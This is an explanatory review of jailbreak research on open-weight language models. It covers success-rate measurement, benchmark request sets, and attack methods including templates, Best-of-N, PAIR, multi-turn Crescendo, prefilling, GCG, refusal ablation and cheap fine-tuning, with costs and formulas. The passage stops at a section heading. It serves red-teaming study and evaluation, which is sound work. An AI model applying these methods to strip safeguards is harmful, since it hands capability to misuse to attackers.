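# Comparing jailbreak attacks on open-weight language models: success rates, costs and the case for stronger attacks

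## What is being measured when open-weight models are attacked?

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known families include Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and gpt-oss. Most developers train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and researchers try jailbreaks on open-weight models to find out how easily the refusals can be overcome. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, and found success rates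 in 66 of them.

### How a model answers and how it refuses

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever the answer already contains. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as

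P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request, yₜ is the next token and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. If it always picks the likeliest token (greedy decoding), the same request produces the same answer every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, a request that meets a refusal now may get a full answer on the next try.

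Refusal training shifts these probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the model is much more likely to open with an apology and less likely to begin complying. The rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening, because text that starts with "I cannot" rarely goes on to give instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that even a model with no safety training will probably produce a safe answer if its output begins with a refusal phrase. It also compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that most of the change in the probabilities was in the first few tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a similar finding, that the first refusal token in a refusal typically appears within the first 20 tokens of output. The models compared in the 2024 paper are no longer current, but the comparison explains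 why some attacks concentrate on the opening words of an answer.

### What changes when the weights are downloaded

Refusal training is one of several layers of protection on a hosted model, which people reach through a company's website or programming interface. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, lists the others: input filters, which screen the request before the model receives it; output filters, which screen the answer before the user sees it; and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls such measures system-level defences because they leave the language model itself unaltered. Refusal training is a model-level defence because it changes the model's parameters.

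Filters run as separate software on the company's servers, but someone who downloads the weights runs them on their own machine and decides what else runs there. A developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider that valuable in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but they point out that any user with access to the model can trivially disable the filter. The company also cannot watch for misuse, close accounts or take the model back. OpenAI reverted to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

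The attack success rate (ASR) for an open-weight model mainly measures how well the refusal behaviour in its weights holds up, whereas the ASR for a hosted service measures the whole system. The gap between the two can be large. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which draws on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

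Anyone who holds a model's parameters can remove its refusals by editing the parameters or training the model further. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and could modify every one to bypass its safety protections. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them difficult.

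### One evaluation from start to finish

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) reports a small experiment that shows all the parts of such a measurement. It tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, for each combination of model and defence. A third model carried out the attack by writing a version of the request, reading the target's reply and trying again, up to ten times. The target's answers were limited to 512 tokens. The judge was a classifier, a model trained only to sort answers, which took the requested behaviour and the answer and returned a yes or a no. At the first yes, the attack stopped and the request counted as broken.

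The rate is then simple arithmetic. For N requests,

ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N,

where Sᵢ is 1 if the attack succeeded on request i and 0 if it failed. Had the attack broken 60 of 300 requests, the ASR would have been 20%, however many of the ten tries each success took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the name misleads on this point, since the figure gives the share of the attacker's goals that were met and not the share of attacks that worked.

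The same experiment also recorded how often the defended model declined harmless prompts. ASR alone is easy to game, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless.

Any such set-up has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they can access and what resources they have. In this experiment, the attacker wants an answer to a given request, can send prompts and read replies, and has ten tries. Researchers often leave the threat model implicit, so readers have to infer it from the number of tries and the kind of access.

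### Ten requests, two rates

To illustrate the effect of the number of tries, suppose that a researcher puts ten harmful requests to a model five times each, using the same attack and sampling the answers at random. The judge marks the 50 answers as follows (the data are imaginary).

| Request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Try 5 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
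| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 to 10 | no | no | no | no | no | no |

One-shot ASR is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds with a single attempt and a single answer. In the first column, the attack succeeded on requests 1 and 2, so the rate is 20%. Best-of-k ASR counts a request as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. The rate is 30% with k = 2, 40% with k = 3, and 60% with k = 5, when requests 1 to 6 count as successes. A researcher could also average over all 50 answers, of which 12 were successes, and report 24%, which is a steadier estimate of the one-shot rate than the first column alone.

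All of these figures are correct for the same model and attack, but they differ in whether the attacker gets one try at a request or several. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 5%, that chance is 23% after five tries and 92% after fifty.

Evaluations differ widely in k. Struppek and colleagues studied prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. They tested 23 prefilling strategies, each in five variants. In one success rate, they counted a strategy as successful on a request if any of its five variants worked. In another, they counted a request as successful if any of the 115 attempts worked, which is best-of-115. As a control, they also asked each request plainly 115 times. With no attack beyond this repetition, the May 2025 update of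 DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Repetition would not have helped under greedy decoding, which gives the same answer to an identical prompt each time.

### The standard request sets

Most researchers draw their requests from a handful of public sets, all of which remain in use in 2026.

AdvBench is the oldest of the five. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it, along with the GCG attack, to test whether one attack string could make a model attempt many different harmful instructions. The paper describes 500 such instructions, but later users count 520.

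HarmBench followed in February 2024 as an attempt to standardise evaluation, after Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. The text behaviours include 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 that refer to a supplied passage of context, so an "ASR on HarmBench" often covers only part of the set.

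*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much. About half of the harmful behaviours are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. Its main purpose is to make results reproducible, and it provides a shared testing pipeline, a leaderboard and an archive of attack prompts.

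StrongREJECT contains 313 prompts in six categories, from disinformation to violence. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose questions with factually checkable answers because they wanted to score how much useful information an answer gives and suspected that many published attacks produced little.

ClearHarm is the newest and narrowest of these sets, with 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built it because other sets include requests that a developer might reasonably allow, or that become harmless if a word is deleted. They wanted requests that a model should refuse however they are worded.

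Wan and colleagues found that AdvBench was the most reused set in their corpus, and they used it for their own experiments, published in November 2026. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports results on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and Struppek and colleagues used ClearHarm and StrongREJECT. The worked example above uses requests from HarmBench. Some testers have begun to write their own sets. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes two new ones that FAR.AI built for its leaderboard of hosted models. One contains technically specific requests, and the other contains broader requests with openly harmful intent.

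AdvBench is the most dated of these sets, and many of its prompts repeat one another. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts, and *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of its entries were near-identical to another entry. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-duplicates, so the set tests fewer distinct things than its size suggests. The sets also borrow from one another. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combined StrongREJECT with AdvBench and, after removing duplicates, kept 288 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Good results on two of these sets are therefore not fully independent.

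The relative difficulty of request sets varies between studies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found it harder to extract harmful answers on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT and two other sets. But *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports substantially higher success rates on 50 ClearHarm requests than on HarmBench, using PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request.

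### Three questions behind one number

A single experiment seldom settles more than one of these questions: whether one attack is better than another, whether one model is safer than another, and whether a real attacker could get useful help. Readers commonly take an attack success rate (ASR) as evidence on all three.

Attacks are the easiest thing to compare, because the researcher can hold the model, the requests, the number of tries and the judge constant and change only the attack. It also helps to know how often unaltered requests succeed. Golchin and Wetter gave such requests to ten models and recorded average success rates of about 4% on AdvBench and StrongREJECT and 11% on HarmBench, so an attack that scores 10% improves on unaltered requests on the first two benchmarks but possibly not on the third.

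A model's safety depends on the best attack that someone could bring against it, but an experiment covers only the attacks that the researcher ran. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was ill-suited to it. When Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, all of them now old, no attack worked well on every model and all the models were vulnerable to at least one attack. A ranking of models based on one attack could therefore change if a different attack were used. In its leaderboard, FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak instead of reporting a success rate. It defines a universal jailbreak as a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker with open weights can also alter the model itself, so a model that resists every prompt in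 the test may still stop refusing after an afternoon of retraining.

Most success rates are least informative about whether the model's answer is useful. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if, for example, the malicious code it wrote does not work. They do this for a sound reason, to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence, but the resulting rate cannot show that anybody obtained working code. Other researchers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their own scoring method comes closer to measuring usefulness, because it gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is.

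An attack's score still doesn't account for what the attacker could have found elsewhere. One of HarmBench's creators took 20 random requests from AdvBench, spent ten minutes on Google and found that half could be answered that way, compared with none of HarmBench's context-based requests. StrongREJECT deliberately uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing model answers would do no damage. A perfect score on that set would show that a model's refusals had failed completely, but researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without the model to learn whether that failure helped anyone.

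## What are the main kinds of attack, and what access does each need?

Someone who has downloaded a model can use every attack available to a user of a hosted model, and several more. The simplest attacks change only the text of the request. Prefilling also requires control over the beginning of the answer, and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) requires calculations that use the model's parameters. Refusal ablation and fine-tuning change the parameters. Researchers call an attack black-box if it needs only prompts and replies, and white-box if it needs access to the model's internals.

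Most published attacks are black-box, meaning they need only prompts and replies. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 34 attacks, of which 25 are black-box. It leaves out prefilling and fine-tuning because it covers jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour, not from outside manipulation. That limit is sensible for a study of prompts, but it excludes much of what an attacker can do with downloaded weights.

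### Template attacks

A template attack places the request inside a fixed framing, such as a role-play, or converts it into an unusual format. The attacker only has to send a prompt and can reuse the same template for any request. The attack requires no search, although an attacker may try several templates in turn.

Users began sharing jailbreak templates on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why these templates work, and researchers still use both. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a harmless-looking instruction about style may rule out the phrases that models usually use to refuse. Once an answer opens without a refusal, the rest tends to continue in the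 same way.

The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a format in which it never learned to refuse.

To check that the content of the instructions mattered, and not just the extra text, Wei and colleagues reversed the rules in one template so that it encouraged apologies instead of forbidding them. GPT-4 then stopped giving harmful answers. Their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The argument about training does not depend on those models, which are long out of date. Wei and colleagues expected that larger models would not resolve the competition between objectives. They also thought larger models might widen the mismatch, because a more capable model can process more formats, unless developers extended safety training to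 match.

### Best-of-N

An attacker can also repeat a request until the model gives a harmful answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) describes an attack that makes up to N attempts, each with small random changes, such as scrambled or oddly capitalised letters, that keep the request readable. The attacker needs a large number of queries and a judge to recognise a success, but no information about the model's probabilities or internals.

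Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when each was asked once in plain words. The rate rose to 41% with up to 100 altered versions of each request, and to 78% with up to 10,000. After 500 attempts, altered text requests succeeded against three leading models at 3.5 to 22 times the rate of repeated plain requests.

The attack doesn't seem to depend on any particular alteration. When Hughes and colleagues resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. They concluded that the attack works by adding variety to the inputs, which gives a model with random outputs more chances to produce an unlikely answer.

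They also found that success grew fairly regularly with N and fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants estimated for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the text success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law of this kind. It also attributes a reported change to faster, exponential growth at large N to the limited size of the datasets. The curve is therefore a reasonable way to extrapolate a little beyond the data, but a poor basis for claims about millions of attempts.

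A best-of-N figure means little unless the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) separates the attack into an encoding, which turns the request into a prompt, and a search, which draws N samples and keeps the first success. Either the encoding or the target, including any defence around it, must involve randomness, so repeating a fixed template achieves nothing under greedy decoding.

The same paper gives an exact way to calculate the rate from stored attempts. If a request has k successes among M attempts, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include a success is

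1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. Averaging this over all requests gives the best-of-N rate. In the imaginary table of ten requests and five tries above, the best-of-2 rate was 30% on the first two tries. The formula uses every possible pair of tries and gives 35%.

### PAIR

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) replaces random changes with rewrites that respond to the target's answers. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced it in October 2023. It uses three models, although the judge can also be a simple rule:

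1. The attacker model receives the harmful goal and writes a prompt intended to get the target to comply.
2. The target model answers that prompt without seeing the earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, assesses what to improve and writes another prompt.

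PAIR searches among ordinary, readable prompts, much as a person would when trying to persuade someone. The attacker needs query access to the target and a second model that will write jailbreak prompts, but does not need the weights of either. A refusal often indicates what the next prompt should avoid. The search ends at the first success or when the budget runs out. A judge's verdicts guide the search and determine whether a prompt has succeeded, so its errors can misdirect the search or stop it at the wrong time.

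In the original PAIR experiments, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, each up to three rounds long, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. Successful attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model of that time, took ten queries on average. Other researchers run PAIR with different budgets. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) used a single exchange of up to ten steps, so its PAIR results come from a much smaller search.

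### Multi-turn attacks

A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in April 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question about the topic, then refers back to the model's replies and asks for a little more each time. If the model refuses, the attacker can withdraw the last message and try a different one. No single message has to contain an openly harmful request, so the attack is harder for an input filter to catch. Russinovich and colleagues first carried it out by hand and then automated it with another language model.

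Multi-turn attacks search for a path through a conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists the decisions involved: what to send next, how to use earlier replies, and when to retry, change direction or stop. Published methods usually bundle these decisions, so one method may beat another because it has better prompts or only because it is allowed more turns and retries.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) investigates why gradual escalation works. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell harmful answers from benign ones using the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on single-turn examples. The researchers then kept a harmful final answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation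 the model received. The classifiers labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful when more of the conversation was included, and the largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

This suggests that the conversation leads the model to process the answer as ordinary, so nothing triggers a refusal. It may also explain why some defences fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts harmful content inside the model. Automated Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of their trials, whereas in earlier work the same defence had reduced the average success rate of a range of single-turn attacks to 3.8%. The evidence about internal activations is thinner, because it comes from a close study of only five conversations.

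Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted the whole conversation into one prompt and obtained nearly the same internal activations. The accumulated context therefore seems to matter more than whether it is built up over several turns. In practice the attacker still needs those turns, because the model has to write the replies that the later messages build on.

### Prefilling

Some templates ask the model to begin its answer in a certain way. Prefilling writes that opening for the model, so the model can't decline to use it. The attacker must control the text after the marker that starts the model's turn. Anyone running a downloaded model can do this because they assemble the whole input themselves.

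Struppek and colleagues trace the technique to work by Vega and others in 2023. Its simplest form needs no search and doesn't change the model's parameters. It exploits the fact that refusal behaviour is concentrated in the opening tokens of a response.

### GCG

GCG also aims at the opening of the answer, but reaches it through the prompt. It adds a string of tokens to the request, usually gibberish to a human reader, and keeps adjusting the string until the model is likely to start by agreeing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced the method in July 2023. The quantity it minimises is

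L(s) = −log P(y* | x, s),

where x is the request, s is the added string and y* is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A lower L means that this opening is more probable. If its probability rises from one in a million to one in two, L falls from 13.8 to 0.7.

The method targets an agreeable opening instead of a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and making the model produce one exact text would be needlessly hard. An agreeable opening also suits any request, so a researcher can optimise one string on many requests at once. The opening restates the request to guard against a false success, in which the string makes the model agree to something else.

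The search is slow because tokens are discrete. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction helps, but a token can only be swapped for another token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible strings of 20 tokens. Even changing one token in such a string leaves about 600,000 options, and measuring the effect of each exactly would take a separate run of the model.

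GCG uses gradients to narrow down these options. A gradient estimates how L would change if the input changed slightly, so it can roughly rank possible replacements. GCG samples from the most promising ones, runs the model on each to measure L directly, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. Chao and colleagues report that a standard run takes around 256,000 queries per request.

Versions of this attack also differ widely in how much computation they need. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a reduced version with at most ten steps of 128 candidates each, or about 1,300 evaluations. It still took 3 to 10 GPU hours for 200 requests on one model, compared with 0.5 to 1 hour for their template attack or PAIR.

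An attacker needs a model's parameters to compute gradients, but that model need not be the final target. An attacker can optimise a string on an open-weight model and then send it to a closed one, which researchers call a transfer attack. In the 2023 experiments, at least one of several transferred strings worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. The paper suggests that the GPT models may have been easier to attack because Vicuna, one of the models used for the optimisation, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Ehghaghi and colleagues achieved a 15% success rate when they transferred strings to Qwen3-8B. An attacker who has the target's weights has little reason to rely on transfer.

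### Refusal ablation

Refusal ablation removes the refusal behaviour inside the model rather than working through prompts. It is based on a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024).

As a model processes text, it carries a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Mathematically the list is a vector, so a consistent pattern of change in the numbers is a direction. Arditi and colleagues ran models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then tested such differences from various layers and token positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each vector x with

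x′ = x − (r · x) r,

which removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest.

The researchers did this to 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and refusals of harmful requests fell sharply in all of them. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the results are much stronger evidence than either alone because they show that the direction can both suppress and cause refusal.

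An attacker can make the change permanent by editing the parameters so that no layer writes along r. The result is an ordinary model file that needs no special prompt. Users often call such models "abliterated". Arditi and colleagues estimated that the edit would cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. The edit requires a set of harmful instructions, but no harmful answers or further training.

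The edited models kept most of their abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the edit. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell consistently. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

The same study offers a partial explanation of how GCG works. In Qwen 1.8B, one optimised string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while a random string of the same length did not. Parts of the model that normally attend to the harmful instruction attended to the string instead. This result comes from one string on one small model, so other strings may work differently.

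Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering a model along any of them had similar effects. It proposes that all kinds of refusal share a core, with additional features for each kind. *Minionese* (2026) reports that, in 2025, Wollschläger and others found families of directions that could each control refusal, and Zhao and others found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after losing the tendency to refuse it.

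These findings complicate ablation, but it can still be effective. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), practitioners have developed variants that remove several directions or adapt to the model's architecture. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used a simple form of ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and raised the success rate on HarmBench from 7% to 97%. However, they tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as a success if any version worked, so a single edited model may have a lower success rate.

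### Fine-tuning attacks

A fine-tuning attack trains the model further on examples of the behaviour that the attacker wants. If uᵢ is a request, aᵢ the desired answer and θ the original parameters, the training looks for a change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log P(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Like GCG, fine-tuning raises the probability of chosen text, but it does so by changing the model's parameters rather than keeping them fixed and searching over tokens. Because parameters can change by tiny amounts, training can follow the gradient directly and avoid GCG's slow trial of candidates.

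*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed that fine-tuning on only 10 to 100 harmful examples largely removed the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even for requests unlike those in the examples. Ten examples with no openly harmful content, written to train the model to put obedience first, had a similar effect. Common harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may partly erase the effects of safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

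A few examples suffice because, as Kuo and colleagues point out, models already hold harmful knowledge from their initial training, so fine-tuning often only removes the refusals. If a model had never learned the material, fine-tuning would have to teach it.

The cost of removing safety training by fine-tuning fell quickly. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the model's refusal rate to about 1% using one GPU and less than $200. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. By July 2024, *Badllama 3* reported doing the same to Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50 with standard methods, and in 30 minutes with newer ones.

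*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the study that the University of Waterloo announced, provides broader and more recent evidence. It tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks, including several kinds of fine-tuning and one that altered internal representations. For each model and attack, the researchers searched over training configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. On every model, the most harmful attack scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1.

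The limit on lost ability matters because careless training can damage a model. Hossain and colleagues found that without the limit, some altered models scored as harmful even though they might no longer have been capable enough to give practical help.

### What open weights allow, and how attacks combine

A hosted service normally returns only text, so an outsider cannot compute gradients through its model or edit its parameters. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. But the company runs that training itself, so it can inspect the data and try to repair the model afterwards, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. An altered open-weight model is also easy to share. *Badllama 3* describes an add-on file of under 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards from any copy of Llama 3.

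Attackers can usually combine these methods because they act on different things. A template changes the wording, Best-of-N changes the number of attempts, prefilling fixes the opening of the response, and ablation alters the parameters. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long prompt full of examples of compliance, which cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that such combinations may be powerful because safety training may cover each technique separately but not their combination, which is another example of mismatched generalisation.

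Adding a second attack does not always help. Kuo and colleagues tested prefilling and ablation on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Prefilling alone succeeded on 37% of requests, ablation alone on 59%, and the two together on 89%. On a version of the model trained to resist tampering, ablation alone succeeded on 22%, but adding prefilling lowered the rate to 13%. Researchers therefore have to test combinations directly, because they cannot calculate the combined success rate from the separate rates.

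The table gives typical effort from the studies above. Refusal ablation and fine-tuning need to be done only once per model, after which every request is an ordinary query. The other methods usually take new effort for each request, although a universal template or GCG string can be reused for many requests.

| Method | Access needed | Typical effort | Leaves the model unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
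| Template attack | Prompts | One query per template, no search | Yes |
| Best-of-N | Prompts and replies | Roughly 100 to 10,000 queries per request | Yes |
| PAIR | Prompts and replies, plus an attacker model and a judge | Up to 90 queries per request in the original version | Yes |
| Multi-turn attack | A continuing conversation | Up to ten turns, plus retries, in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes |
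| Prefilling | The start of the answer | One query, no search in the simplest form | Yes |
| GCG | Gradients from the target or a similar model | About 256,000 queries per request in a standard run | Yes |
| Refusal ablation | The parameters | Under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model (2024) | No |
| Fine-tuning attack | The parameters, or a fine-tuning service | Under $2.50 and 45 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model (2024) | No |

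## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. In an example like theirs, researchers test a new jailbreak and an older one on the same model and get attack success rates of 65% and 40%. The new attack succeeded more often in that experiment, but calling it the better attack is a broader claim, because it also covers requests and answers that the researchers never collected. Doctors make the same kind of inference when they apply the results of a trial to future patients. They would reject a trial that reported survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one, and adding more patients would not fix the mismatch.

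### What a success rate estimates

A measured success rate estimates the probability that an attack achieves its goal on a certain kind of request. Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability through a threat model, which specifies a criterion for what counts as a harmful answer, the population of requests that an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. An experiment approximates the criterion with a judge and the population with a set of requests.

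Two attack success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Precise measurement doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, a researcher who defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" could measure the rate of such answers perfectly and learn nothing about safety. A larger request set reduces random error but cannot fix a mismatch between the two probabilities. Random error is considerable in small experiments. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

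Mismatches are common because researchers use "attack success rate" for several quantities. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine versions of PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests. Each version combined one of three instruction templates for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, the nine versions had an average success rate of 39.7%. The best version reached 69%, and 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one version. A paper could report any of these figures as PAIR's success rate on that model.

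The gaps were wider for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a code within the prompt and then makes the request in that code. Across 36 versions of the attack on the same model, the average success rate was 16% and the best version reached 81%. For every request, at least one version succeeded.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" in two ways. Some mean the share of requests on which at least one version works, which would be 88% in the PAIR example. Others mean the success rate of the best single version, which would be 69%. If researchers choose the best version using the same requests on which they report its score, the second figure may overstate how well that version would do on new requests.

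Which success rate to use depends on the attacker. Someone who will try every version should expect to succeed on about 88% of such requests, and Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use this figure when deciding what to fix. If an attacker can use only one version and doesn't know in advance which is best, they should expect a success rate closer to the average.

### One answer against 392

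Chouldechova and colleagues' main case is a 2023 paper by Huang and others, which introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each token, such as temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. Huang and others reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

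The two figures come from different procedures. For GCG, the researchers optimised a string for 500 steps and then generated a single answer, so the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight answers with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed only that one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the sampling, using a scoring model to pick the answer gave only slightly lower rates than having the judge assess every answer, so the 0.89 is close to a best-of-392 rate.

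If each of k answers to a given request independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.01 and k is 392, the result is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 would have a success rate of about 98% under the procedure used for Generation Exploitation.

The formula can also be used to calculate p from a best-of-392 rate. If every request had the same p, a rate of 0.89 would require a p of about 0.0056, or one success in roughly 180 answers, and a rate of 0.31 would require less than one success in 1,000. GCG also reached 0.31, but with one answer per request.

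Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using 392 of the 500 strings it produces during optimisation. Even then, GCG's search would take far more computation, so Generation Exploitation might well do better in a comparison that accounted for this. Huang and others may have been right that their attack was better, but the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is not evidence of that.

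### Why retries can reverse a ranking

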